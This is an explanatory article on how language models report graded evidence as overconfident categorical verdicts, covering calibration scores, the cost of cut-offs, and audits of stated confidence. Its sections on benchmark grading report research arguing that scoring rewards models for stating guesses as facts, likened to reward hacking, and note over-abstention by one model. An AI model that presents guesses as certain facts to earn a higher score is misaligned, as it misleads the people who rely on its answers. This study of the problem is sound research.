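# Overconfident discretization: how language models turn graded evidence into categorical verdicts

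## Graded evidence, categorical verdicts and overconfidence

Evidence for a claim usually comes in degrees, but large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, often answer questions about it with a plain label. When the label sounds more certain than the evidence justifies, as it can, this is called overconfident discretization. It matters because organisations now use these models to screen documents, moderate posts and grade the output of other models, and the people who act on the labels often never see how strong the evidence was.

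An insurer gives a model a claim file in which a homeowner reports that a pipe burst on a frosty January night and flooded the kitchen. A plumber's note and photographs fit this account, but the water bill began to rise in December, which points to an older leak. Suppose that the file supports the homeowner's claim to about 65%, meaning that about 65 of every 100 files with evidence like this would turn out to involve a burst pipe. The insurer asks whether the pipe burst that night, and the model answers "yes".

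The 65% is a graded assessment, a judgment that comes in degrees. Other examples are a severity rating and an estimate of the share of people who would agree with a statement. The "yes" is a verdict, a categorical output such as a label, a rank or a recommendation. The model here is a model judge, a language model that labels, scores or compares texts.

Whether "yes" is a good answer at 65% depends on how the insurer will use it. It is the right answer if the insurer pays whenever a burst is more likely than not, but a poor one if the insurer wants to know which files deserve a second look, because a file at 99% would also get a "yes". The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science makes the general point that where an automatic classifier's cut-off belongs depends partly on what the possible outcomes are worth.

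### Three things that come in degrees

Whether the pipe burst that night is a question of fact, and a specialist who cut out the pipe could probably settle it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* entry calls this a "relative borderline case", meaning that the question has a determinate answer but the means of finding it are inadequate. For example, some murder inquiries stalled because the suspect had an identical twin, until detectives learned that identical twins have different fingerprints. A probability fully describes this kind of uncertainty, because there are two possible outcomes and one number gives the chance of both. Over many files, the probabilities can be checked against what is later discovered.

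The probability of a burst is separate from the severity of the damage, so a 65% chance of a burst gives no information about the repair bill. Google's *Safety settings*, a page for developers who use its Gemini models, illustrates the difference with two sentences, "The robot punched me" and "The robot slashed me up". The first might be more likely to count as unsafe, while a reader might consider the second more severe. The filter described on that page blocks content by probability alone. Google's *Safety and content filters*, written for its cloud service, describes separate scores from 0 to 1 for probability and severity. In a sample output, one response scores 0.95 for the probability of being dangerous content and only 0.43 for severity. Severity can be uncertain too, and describing that uncertainty takes a set of probabilities, one for each range of costs, such as a 20% chance that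 the repair costs more than $20,000. Even the full set describes uncertainty about the size of the damage rather than the size itself.

Now suppose the policy covers only "sudden" damage, and everybody agrees that the pipe dripped for nine days and then gave way. No specialist can settle whether that was sudden. The Stanford entry calls this an absolute borderline case, where no method of inquiry would help because the question itself is incomplete. Its example is a boy who may or may not be obese. His mother can calculate his body mass index and then consult a chart of weight for height, and each step settles some cases but not others. If no possible method would settle his case, the problem is in the concept of obesity. The mathematician Émile Borel, quoted in the Open Encyclopedia, thought such questions "badly put, if one requires a yes or no answer."

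Two competent speakers can disagree about a case like this without either being mistaken, since they may put the boundary of "sudden" in different places. A single insurance adjuster may also find both "sudden" and "gradual" defensible. A rater's response set is the set of options the rater considers defensible for an item. A forced choice requires exactly one option, with no ties or abstentions, so it records one member of that set and drops the rest. Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026), in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, point to a related source of disagreement in words with several separate meanings, such as "harmful", which can refer to physical, emotional or reputational harm.

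Philosophers dispute whether probabilities can describe vagueness. Borel thought they could. In the Open Encyclopedia's illustration of his idea, the threshold for "tall" varies around 180 cm with a standard deviation of 5 cm, so a man of 185 cm counts as tall with a probability of about 0.84. Epistemicists can also use probabilities, because they think vague words have sharp boundaries that nobody can locate, which makes vagueness a kind of ignorance. Stephen Schiffer objects with the case of Donald, who is borderline old and borderline bald. If each had an independent probability of 50%, the probability that Donald is both would be 25%. Schiffer argues that one should be just as confident that Donald is both old and bald as one is of each separately. Many-valued logic, which uses degrees of truth, gives "old and bald" the lower of the two values, which here is 0.5.

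Schiffer's example is a reason to ask what a figure of 65% for "sudden" means, though it does not settle the dispute. The figure may be an ordinary probability about adjusters, meaning that 65 of 100 would use the word. On most views of vagueness, it cannot be the chance that further inquiry would show the leak was sudden. Many actual files involve both factual uncertainty and vagueness, because the adjuster is unsure how long the pipe dripped and how long is too long to count as sudden.

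### Three faults that can occur separately

Discretization means reporting a graded assessment with only a few distinct values. Coarsening is discretization done on purpose by a person or designer who chooses the cut-offs. For example, *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) gives a model ten phrases for its confidence, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", with "Likely" standing for 0.6 to 0.7. On this scale the right answer for the burst pipe is "Likely". This loses the difference between a file at 61% and a file at 69%, but it does not overstate the evidence and it leaves the question open. Adding values is not always an improvement. A model that put the burst pipe at 64.7% would show false precision, since a plumber's note and a water bill cannot support distinctions that fine.

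Overconfidence is stated or implied certainty that exceeds the rate at which the statements prove correct. A model can be overconfident even when it uses many different values. For example, it could use every whole number in the middle of the scale but place each file fifteen points too high, so that the burst pipe gets 80% instead of 65% and a file at 52% gets 67%. Files with different probabilities would still get different values, in the right order.

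A categorical verdict can also be inappropriate when the model's stated probability is accurate. Suppose 53 of 100 adjusters would call the nine-day drip sudden, and the model writes "sudden, 53%". The figure accurately forecasts what the next adjuster would write, and it is neither coarse nor overconfident. The file still goes to the payments department labeled "sudden", even though the question has no settled answer.

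In practice, an unwarranted verdict often comes with too much certainty as well. *Not Self-Decidable* (2026) examined whether language models can tell which conditions an automatic checker of AI agents can verify. Models gave decisive but opposite answers, whereas one would expect shared uncertainty if some conditions were just ambiguous. The same model also reversed its answer when the wording changed but the meaning did not. The paper acknowledges that some of the conditions have no true classification, and argues that a single model's confident label for them is meaningless.

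Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, found the other two faults together when they asked six models to rate their confidence from 0 to 100. The models used between 15 and 28 of the 101 possible values. Their ratings were also too high. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 68% of its answers a confidence of 100, but 79% of those answers were correct.

### Calibration and discrimination

Judging whether 65% was a good figure requires many answers, because in a single file the pipe either burst or did not. Suppose the model names the cause of the damage in ten files, choosing from a list of five causes, and gives a verbalized confidence with each answer, meaning a confidence level expressed as a number or in words. Six answers are right and four are wrong.

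Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so that claims made at 70% are right 70% of the time. Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. If six of a model's ten answers are right and it writes 60% beside each, it is perfectly calibrated but has no discriminative power, so a clerk with time to recheck four files can't use the numbers to choose which four. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) give the same example of a constant 0.6 in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*.

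Suppose instead that the model assigns 80% confidence to five answers, four of which are right, and 40% to the other five, two of which are right. (With five causes to choose from, an answer at 40% can still be the best guess.) The model is again perfectly calibrated, but now the clerk knows to start with the 40% answers, which include three of the four mistakes.

Researchers put numbers on these properties with a few standard scores. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

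Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (cᵢ − zᵢ)²

N is the number of answers, cᵢ the confidence in answer i and zᵢ its outcome. Lower is better. Expected calibration error, or ECE, first groups the answers into bins of similar confidence. It then takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, with more weight for bins that hold more answers:

ECE = Σ (n(b)/N) × |acc(b) − conf(b)|

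Here n(b) is the number of answers in bin b, acc(b) is the share of them that are right, and conf(b) is their average confidence. The sum runs over all bins.

The usual score for discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that, when one right and one wrong answer are drawn at random, the right answer has the higher confidence. AUROC is the share of these bets won, with a tie counted as half a win. A score of 0.5 is no better than a coin flip, and 1 is perfect.

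| Confidence beside the ten answers | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% for all ten | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| 80% for five (four right), 40% for five (two right) | 0 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| 95% and 85% for the same two groups | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.71 |
| 100% for all ten | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

Raising the 80% and 40% answers to 95% and 85% does not change AUROC, because the order of the answers stays the same, but it increases ECE from 0 to 0.30. The bottom row shows the results for ten bare verdicts if the reader takes each as certain. The Brier score depends on both calibration and discrimination, so it is better for the original 80% and 40% answers than for the constant 60%, although both have an ECE of 0.

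An AUROC of 0.71 is realistic. Yona and colleagues reviewed published results on factual questions and found most values between 0.70 and 0.85. In their simulation, a model with an AUROC of 0.71 and an error rate of 25% loses 52% of its correct answers if it withholds its least confident answers until the error rate falls to 5%.

A model's calibration can improve without its discrimination improving. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, trained the open model Qwen3-8B with a reward that included a penalty for the squared error of its stated confidence. ECE fell during training, but AUROC did not rise, and the model kept using only a few confidence values.

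Even a good AUROC can mislead. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) simulated 100,000 questions with ten answers each and a confidence estimator based only on how easy each question was. The estimator gave right and wrong answers to the same question identical confidence, yet it reached a perfect ECE and an AUROC of 0.83.

All these scores require a correct answer for each item, and the nine-day drip has none. Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022), in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, argue that measuring calibration against the majority label is unsound in theory when people inherently disagree, and propose comparing a model's predictions with the spread of human judgments on each item. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) accepts this criticism but keeps a form of ECE that draws the "right" label at random from the annotators' labels, arguing that it measures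 the overconfidence a user would meet in practice.

### Where the degree can disappear

The 65% can be lost at four points between the claim file and the clerk. The first is the model's internal state, the numbers it computes from the file before it writes anything. If these numbers don't reflect the awkward water bill, no later step can restore the 65%. Yona and colleagues call uncertainty at this stage intrinsic, to distinguish it from the uncertainty in an answer's wording. They count a model as uncertain if it would be likely to give a conflicting answer when asked the same question again. They also cite confident errors as evidence that the internal state often lacks the information needed to tell right answers from wrong ones.

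The degree can also vanish at the choice of an output token, a token being one of the short pieces of text that a model writes in sequence. Before each piece the model assigns a probability to every candidate, its token probability. Say that "yes" gets 0.65 and "no" gets 0.35. A system that always takes the likeliest candidate writes "yes" every time. A system that draws at random in these proportions writes "yes" in about 65 of 100 runs, but the clerk sees only one run. (Token probabilities are about text, and nothing guarantees that 0.65 on the word "yes" equals the chance that the pipe burst.)

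Written numbers lose detail in the same way. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) compared the confidence figures that a model wrote with an average over the digits it might have written, weighted by their token probabilities. The written figures took at most 12 distinct values on any dataset, while the averages took at least 630. Some of that extra detail is probably false precision, though the paper found useful information in the digit probabilities. Written confidence can also be far higher than confidence calculated from token probabilities. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), an audit of five models, it averaged 25 to 60 percentage points higher on the same items.

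Whoever writes the question sets the response format. If the insurer's form accepts only "yes" or "no", a model with an accurate estimate of 65% cannot report it. Google's cloud filter also coarsens its scores at this point. It converts each score into one of four levels, from negligible to high, and the developer chooses the level at which blocking starts.

Finally, the clerk who reads the answer may drop its uncertainty. Gur-Arieh and colleagues, who study how models settle on one meaning of an open term, suggest that people often treat a model's output as *the* answer, whereas they might treat a colleague's as something to think about. If a model writes "probably, though the December water bill points the other way", the clerk may still enter "burst pipe confirmed". Anyone who later audits the insurer's records could easily attribute that certainty to the model, although the clerk added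 it.

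## Theory: what a cut-off discards and why scoring rewards verdicts

The Brier score makes it possible to work out how much accuracy disappears when a "yes" replaces the 65%. Suppose that a model's probabilities, written p, are perfectly calibrated, and that somebody replaces each p with a report v. The report may be a rounded figure, or a "yes" that the reader takes to mean 100%, but it must depend only on p. The outcome y is 1 if the pipe burst and 0 if it did not. The error of the report has two parts:

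v − y = (v − p) + (p − y)

Squaring gives the square of each part plus twice their product. Over many files the product averages out to zero, because among files with the same p a calibrated model's errors p − y cancel. This leaves

E[(v − y)²] = E[(p − y)²] + E[(v − p)²]

where E is the average over files. The expected Brier score therefore rises by E[(v − p)²], which is zero only if every report equals p. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) describes the same property from the forecaster's side: any departure from the forecaster's true probability makes the expected score worse. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property strictly proper.

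Files with the same report form a category. If m is the average p in a category, the average of (v − p)² there equals

variance of p within the category + (v − m)²

The variance is the error that comes from using a coarse category, and no choice of v can reduce it. The squared gap is the error added by attaching the wrong figure to that category. The figure is overconfident when v is closer to 0 or 1 than the category's mean is.

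The table below works this out for a set of files in which every probability from 0 to 1 is equally common.

| What the insurer reads | Added by coarseness | Added by the wrong figure | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exact probability | 0 | 0 | 0.1667 |
| Ten equal bands, each reported at its mean | 0.0008 | 0 | 0.1675 |
| Two bands, reported as 25% and 75% | 0.0208 | 0 | 0.1875 |
| Two bands, reported as 0% and 100% | 0.0208 | 0.0625 | 0.2500 |
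| 50% for every file | 0.0833 | 0 | 0.2500 |

Moving from exact probabilities to two categories worsens the score from 0.167 to 0.188. Treating those categories as a certain "no" and a certain "yes" worsens it further to 0.25, so overconfidence accounts for three-quarters of the total increase. By this measure, a reader who takes the verdicts as certain does no better than someone who assigns 50% to every file.

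The proportions depend on the files, and bare verdicts do the most harm where the evidence is middling. If every file stood at 65%, like the burst pipe, reading "yes" as 100% would add 0.1225, none of it from coarseness. If every file stood at 2% or 98%, verdicts would add only 0.0004.

Overconfidence of this kind is also easier to repair than coarseness. An insurer that finds from its old files that 75% of the "yes" answers were right can treat the next "yes" as a 75% probability. *Calibeating* (2022) shows that replacing each category with its observed frequency gives the lowest Brier score that any relabelling can reach. But the insurer still cannot tell which "yes" stood for 51% and which for 99%. *Calibrating sufficiently* (2021) calls the loss from such pooling "grouping loss" and notes that it can remain even when every group is perfectly calibrated.

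Forecasters often write the Brier score in a form that Allan Murphy published in 1973:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the average squared gap between the reports and the observed frequencies in their categories, so despite the name, lower is better. Resolution is the variance of those frequencies around the overall frequency, and uncertainty is the score from reporting the overall frequency every time. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) gives the algebra for a finite number of categories, and *Proper Calibeating* (2026) extends the split between calibration and the remaining loss to all proper scoring rules. For the 0% and 100% reports in the table, the sum is 0.0625 − 0.0625 + 0.25 = 0.25. Exact probabilities would have a resolution of 0.0833. The two verdicts keep 75% of that, but their overconfidence adds an equal amount to the reliability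 term, so they score no better than reporting the overall frequency every time.

All this assumes that the original probabilities were calibrated. A coarser report loses nothing when the finer distinctions don't match real differences in how often the event occurs. For example, if a model gives 61% on some files and 69% on others, but 65% of each group turn out to involve a burst pipe, then reporting 65% for both groups improves the Brier score by 0.0016.

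### Splitting a scale at its middle

Psychologists have long divided graded scales into "high" and "low". *The Cost of Dichotomization* (Cohen, 1983) calculates how much this weakens the correlation between two variables that jointly follow a normal distribution. Splitting one of them at its median multiplies the correlation by about 0.80, which reduces the share of variance explained to 0.637 of its original value. This figure corresponds to the 75% of resolution retained in the table. It is lower because a normal distribution has long tails, so each half pools very extreme cases with moderate ones.

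For a cut at any other point, the multiplier is

h / √(s(1 − s))

where h is the height of the standard normal curve at the cut and s is the share of cases on one side of it. At the median, h is 0.3989 and s is 0.5, which gives 0.798. One standard deviation from the mean, the multiplier falls to 0.662. Cohen notes that researchers often choose such a cut in order to isolate "clear-cut" cases, a habit he found common in psychiatric research.

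He also expressed the loss as a number of people. With a true correlation of 0.30 and 80 people, a standard test on the graded scale has a 78% chance of detecting the relationship. After a median split the chance is 57%, the same as the graded scale would give with 50 people, so the researcher has in effect discarded the data from 30 of the 80. The loss is about 38% of the sample over a range of correlations. It rises to about 55% if the cut is one standard deviation from the mean, and to 60% if the researcher splits both variables at the median.

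In the insurer's case, an analyst who compares a model's "yes" and "no" labels with repair costs in 1,000 files might learn about as much as they would from graded scores for 620 files. That estimate assumes roughly normal scores and a cut near the middle. Cohen thought the multipliers could be 1% to 15% higher in real data. A paper co-written by Delaney and Maxwell shows that splitting predictors sometimes inflates an apparent effect instead of weakening it.

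### One cut-off, several users

A better Brier score is only useful if it leads to better decisions, and a single decision may need much less than a probability. Say that acting on a false alarm costs F and failing to act on a real event costs M. If the probability of the event is p, acting costs (1 − p)F on average and not acting costs pM. Acting is cheaper when

p > F / (F + M)

If the claims department considers a wrong payment as bad as a wrong refusal, its threshold for a burst pipe is 50%. If a calibrated model writes "yes" whenever the probability is above 50%, a more detailed answer would not change any payment.

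The insurer's fraud team uses the same files to look for old leaks. An inspection costs $300 and saves a $6,000 payment if it finds one. A needless inspection therefore costs $300 and a missed leak costs a net $5,700, so the team's threshold for inspecting is a 5% chance of an old leak. The burst-pipe file has a 35% chance, but the team receives only a "yes" for a burst pipe.

Suppose again that all probabilities are equally common, and consider only the files with a "yes". With exact probabilities, the team would inspect the files with more than a 5% chance of an old leak, and its needless inspections and missed leaks would cost an average of $210 per file. With only the labels and the knowledge that a quarter of "yes" files hide an old leak, it would inspect them all, at an average cost of $225. If it treated every "yes" as certain, it would inspect none, at an average cost of $1,425. Here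 too, losing the exact probabilities adds only $15 per file, while false certainty adds another $1,200. The label is still useless to the team, however, because without the exact probabilities it would inspect every "no" file as well.

Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, notes that proper scoring rules are mixtures of scores for single thresholds. The Brier score gives every threshold from 0 to 1 equal weight, so it measures how well a report would serve users with every possible trade-off between false positives and false negatives. The same verdicts can therefore be ideal for the claims department and no better than a constant 50% on the Brier score.

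A designer who knows the one user and the user's costs can therefore put the cut-off in the right place and discard the rest. When the costs change, or somebody else picks up the file, the designer has to go back to the probability. (The argument also takes for granted that people apply their thresholds correctly to a number, which experiments with human decision-makers put in doubt.)

### Three times "no"

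Verdicts cause a different problem when they serve as evidence for a further judgment. Suppose one file in ten involves an old leak, so the prior odds (the odds before anyone looks at the evidence) are 1 to 9. The insurer has one model read the water bill, another a photograph of rust, and a third a neighbor's statement. Each finding is four times as likely if the leak is old as if it is not, which is a likelihood ratio of 4.

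Multiplying the prior odds by the likelihood ratio gives the new odds. With one finding, the odds of an old leak are 4 to 9, a probability of 4/13, or about 31%. An old leak is therefore less likely than not, so each model answers "no", and a clerk who counts votes sees a unanimous "no".

If the findings are independent given whether the leak was old, their likelihood ratios multiply to 64, which makes the odds 64 to 9 and the probability 88%. The right answer to the insurer's question is therefore "yes", although each model correctly answered "no" from the part of the evidence it saw. The clerk cannot work this out from the verdicts, because three findings that each pointed away from an old leak, with likelihood ratios of one quarter, would produce the same three answers but bring the probability below 0.2%.

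Graded reports make the correct calculation possible but do not guarantee it. A clerk who averages three figures of 31% still gets 31%. The clerk should instead divide the odds in each report by the prior odds, which recovers the factor of 4, and then multiply the prior odds by all three factors. This works only if the findings are independent. If the neighbor knew about the leak only from reading the water bill, the neighbor's statement adds no evidence, and counting it would make the result overconfident. Because the calculation needs graded reports, a system that passes judgments from one model to another should generally apply a cut-off only once, at the end.

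### Why grading rewards a guess

The harms described above fall on the people who use a model's answers, but developers train and choose models partly by their scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that this scoring encourages models to state guesses as facts. The paper defines a hallucination as a plausible falsehood, such as an invented date of birth.

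Most benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model's best answer has probability p of being right, giving it earns p points on average, while abstaining earns none. Any guess with some chance of being right therefore scores better on average than abstaining, even a 1 in 365 guess at someone's birthday. Kalai and colleagues compare two hypothetical models with the same knowledge, one that signals when it is uncertain and never hallucinates, and one that guesses whenever it is uncertain. The model that guesses gets the higher score.

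In a review of ten popular benchmarks, nine graded answers simply as right or wrong. The exception, WildBench, has a language model grade answers from 1 to 10, but its instructions may still place "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains hallucinations. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) adds that a random guess on a multiple-choice question has a positive expected score even if the model knows nothing, whereas guessing on an open question helps only if the model has some information about the answer.

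Kalai and colleagues use grading to explain why models answer when they are unsure. They attribute the lack of knowledge itself to pretraining, in which a model learns from a large body of text. Arbitrary facts such as birthdays follow no pattern that a model could learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after pretraining. Later training could teach it to say "I don't know" in those cases, but right-or-wrong benchmarks give no credit for that.

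Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in each question and to deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The expected score from answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

which is positive only if p is greater than t. This is the action threshold of the previous pages in another form, with t/(1 − t) as the cost of a false alarm and the one point forgone as the cost of a miss. The penalty is 1 point at t = 0.5, 3 points at t = 0.75 (a slip in the paper gives 2) and 9 points at t = 0.9. Kalai and colleagues want the threshold to appear in the question because otherwise models would have to guess how cautious to be, and no single model would do best under every penalty. They call the resulting skill behavioral calibration: the model answers when its confidence exceeds the stated target and abstains when it does not.

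### Objections and later tests

Some training experiments support the claim that rewards matter. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) gave Qwen3-8B the same reward for admitting uncertainty as for a correct answer. The model then declined to answer 55% of the questions in PopQA, a factual test, mostly those it would have got wrong. Its accuracy on the questions it still attempted rose from 22% to 40%, so most of those answers were still wrong. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) likewise found that the size of the reward for abstaining controls the trade-off between accuracy and hallucination.

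Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, reject the incentive explanation. They argue that a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, only continues patterns of text and cannot detect when a fact is missing, so no reward can teach it when to abstain. In their experiments, they eliminated false answers by adding an external system that checked each claim against a structured store of facts and blocked those that failed.

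The evidence counts against the strong form of this objection. After training, Qwen3-8B abstained mainly on questions it would have got wrong, which would be unlikely if the model had no usable signal. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* also found that Gemma 3 27B, when free to abstain but given no threshold, abstained more often as its confidence fell. It was equally likely to answer or abstain at a confidence of about 39%. Ackermann and Emanuilov's claim that incentives cannot supply knowledge is more defensible, but a model can avoid falsehoods without knowing more by answering less often. This is why a talk by one of the original paper's authors, also called *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, can hold that later training could in principle reduce hallucinations to zero.

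*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that models can reproduce familiar human misconceptions, so some confident errors are not guesses. A model that assigns 95% probability to a popular myth will repeat it even under a threshold of 0.9, and it will be following the rule correctly. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) observes that Kalai and colleagues name both missing knowledge and bad incentives as causes but do not separate the two empirically. OpenAI's summary of their paper, *Why language models hallucinate*, makes the more modest claim that hallucinations persist "partly" because of how evaluations work.

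Benchmarks are only one source of pressure. Developers often train models on human preferences between pairs of answers, and *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that this teaches models to write in the confident, fluent style that annotators prefer. Moon's data fit that account. He compared successive training stages of four families of open models, and in all four, the probability that a model assigned to its chosen multiple-choice option rose during preference training. The gap between that probability and accuracy grew by about 9 percentage points on average, while accuracy hardly changed. Because Moon compared released models, his results do not show which feature of the preference data was responsible.

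Moon mainly tested whether models follow a stated threshold. He added the rule of Kalai and colleagues to factual questions and tested 12 versions of open models with roughly 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a threshold of 0.75, they abstained on 20% of questions. Adding a line that told them to reply only with an answer or with "I abstain" raised this to 91%. With that line, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the abstention rate by less than one percentage point. Without it, the models abstained slightly less often at the stricter threshold, when they should have abstained more.

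Abstention was already above 90%, so it had little room to rise. However, four other models that abstained on only 38% to 66% of questions also hardly reacted to the threshold. Moon also told the models how likely their answer was to be correct, so they only had to compare that probability with the threshold. They averaged 0.04 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it strictly.

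These were small models, and larger ones do respond somewhat to the threshold. Moon reports that in a 2026 version of their paper, Kalai and colleagues tested four frontier models, which abstained more often as the threshold rose. But at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, all four scored lower than a program that always abstains. Models can also be too cautious. Moon cites a finding by Kumaran and colleagues that GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions when the threshold was only 10%. These results mean that changing the instructions on a benchmark will not be enough, but they don't refute the incentive argument, since the models had probably had little training under such rules.

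Live Science's *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow* accepts the mathematics but warns that the remedy would harm the user experience. If users prefer a confident guess to "I don't know", developers have a commercial reason to keep their models guessing, whatever the benchmarks reward.

### Coarse confidence remains unexplained

The incentive argument covers only the choice between answering and abstaining. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their framework does not distinguish degrees of uncertainty, and they call its categories of correct, incorrect and "I don't know" a "false trichotomy". A model that followed a threshold of 0.75 perfectly would give the same answer at 76% confidence as at 99%. Knowing the cut-off would help the reader, but they still would not know how far above it the model's confidence was.

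Repeating a question at several thresholds could in principle recover a model's degree of confidence. If a model answers at 0.5 and 0.75 but declines at 0.9, its decisions imply a confidence between 0.75 and 0.9. This works only if the decisions are consistent, and Moon found that they often were not. Under the original wording, the decisions on an average of 13.5% of questions formed a pattern that no fixed level of confidence could produce, such as declining at one threshold and answering at a higher one. For one of the 12 models, the figure was 40%.

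Right-or-wrong grading also doesn't reward a model for giving one confidence level rather than another when asked, because "Paris, 70%" earns the same mark as "Paris, 100%". It therefore cannot explain why the models that Dai and Wang tested used so few of the available values. Annotators' preference for confident prose might explain why the values are high, but not why there are so few.

Grading stated confidence with a proper scoring rule would reward models for reporting their real probabilities, but would add little reward for reporting them finely. In the table above, ten well-placed bands score only 0.0008 worse than exact probabilities. This may partly explain why Qwen3-8B kept using only a few confidence values when Wang, Luo and colleagues trained it with a squared-error penalty. Once those values are roughly right on average, further training can reduce the penalty only a little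 unless the model can also learn to separate its right answers from its wrong ones.

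## Audits of the confidence that models state

To audit stated confidence, researchers give a model questions with known answers, ask how sure it is of each answer, and compare its stated confidence with the share it got right. Anyone can audit a commercial model this way, because the method needs only the text that the model writes. Audits can detect overconfidence and count the confidence levels a model uses, but they cannot show whether the model had a finer assessment before it wrote the number.

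### A few favorite numbers

Dai and Wang tested six models on 1,000 exam questions from MMLU, 1,319 grade-school math problems from GSM8K, and 817 questions about common misconceptions from TruthfulQA. The models rated their confidence from 0 (none) to 100 (absolute certainty), and three values made up 78% to 92% of each model's ratings.

| Model | Commonest rating | Share of answers with that rating | Accuracy of those answers | Distinct values used |
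|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95 | 42% | 85% | 21 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90 | 36% | 79% | 28 |
| Qwen3-235B | 95 | 51% | 83% | 19 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 90 | 39% | 76% | 24 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 68% | 79% | 17 |
| Qwen3-30B | 100 | 56% | 71% | 15 |

These figures should be treated with caution because they cannot all be correct. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 78% of questions correctly overall, so the table implies that about 65% of its wrong answers had a confidence of 100. When AUROC compares a right answer with one of these, the right answer can at best tie. That limits the AUROC to about 0.57, or 0.62 if it is calculated for each question set and then averaged, but the paper reports 0.79. For all six models, accuracy at the most common rating also falls by exactly four percentage points from MMLU to GSM8K and by exactly four more from GSM8K to TruthfulQA, which would hardly ever happen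 with real measurements. The reported GSM8K scores for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are also only 78% and 75%, although leading models have scored above 90% on that test for years.

Other studies found the same general pattern. The classification study described earlier found at most 12 distinct written confidence values on any dataset. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026), six chat models gave multiples of five in 91% of their ratings on one test. Newer models' ratings can cluster just as tightly. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026), GPT-5.6-sol answered 41 questions about financial documents three times each, and all 123 confidence ratings were between 90 and 100.

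### Changing the scale

Dai and Wang also tested whether lowering the upper limit of the confidence scale from 100 to 5, 10, 20 or 50 would help. They added the small model Llama-3-8B-Instruct for this comparison. By their main measure, all seven models did best on the 0 to 20 scale, with an average of 0.82, compared with 0.76 on the 0 to 100 scale and 0.70 on the 0 to 5 scale. They recommend 0 to 20 as an alternative to 0 to 100.

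The measure is a ratio of two quantities from signal detection theory, which studies how well an observer can tell a signal from noise. If an adjuster sorts claim files into burst pipes and old leaks, d′ ("d-prime") measures how well the decisions separate the two kinds. If the adjuster also rates their confidence in each decision, meta-d′ measures how well the ratings separate right decisions from wrong ones. Meta-d′ is in the same units as d′ because it is the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce ratings as informative as the adjuster's. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, explain that if meta-d′ is 70% of d′, the confidence ratings miss 30% of the evidence available for the decisions.

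The formula that Dai and Wang print for meta-d′ is different:

z(H) − z(F)

Fleming and Lau use the name "type 2 d′" for z(H) − z(F), where H is the share of right answers with confidence above a cut-off, F is the share of wrong answers above it, and z converts each share into standard deviations of a normal distribution. They consider this measure problematic because it can change when an observer simply becomes more confident about everything.

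The paper's d′ also comes from stated confidence, using the same formula with a different cut-off. If the calculations followed the printed formulas, the ratio compares one quantity with itself, and it would always equal 1 if the two cut-offs were the same. An earlier version of Cacioli's *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) used a similar ratio. Cacioli then dropped it, explaining that open-ended questions involve no choice between two alternatives, so there is no real d′ to put in the denominator.

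Changing the scale makes this worse. With a cut-off at 90% of the range, a score of 95 counts as high confidence on a 0 to 100 scale, but only a 5 does on a 0 to 5 scale. Scores could therefore differ between scales just because the cut-off falls in a different place.

ECE avoids these problems, and it is also lower on the 0 to 20 scale, averaging 0.10 instead of 0.13 across the six main models. However, ECE depends on how the auditor groups the answers. For GPT-5.2 on MMLU, the 0 to 20 scale reduces it from 0.082 to 0.054 with bins of equal width, but only from 0.051 to 0.048 with bins that hold equal numbers of answers. The evidence that the 0 to 20 scale is better is therefore weak. Using that scale would do little harm, though, since 21 evenly used values add only about 0.0002 to the Brier score by the arithmetic of the previous section.

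In two further experiments, models adapted poorly to unfamiliar scales. One experiment kept the upper limit at 100 and raised the lower limit, still labeled "no confidence", to 20, 40 or 60. Raising it to 20 made little difference. When it was 60, ratings bunched near the top, and the middle 90% of Qwen3-30B's ratings spanned only about one point of the 40-point range.

The other experiment used irregular ranges such as 0 to 73, 14 to 86 and 7 to 79. About a fifth of the whole numbers in these ranges are multiples of five, but every model chose multiples of five for more than two-thirds of its ratings. On a scale from 3 to 38, up to 21% of a model's ratings were clearly outside the permitted range.

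### The preference for round numbers

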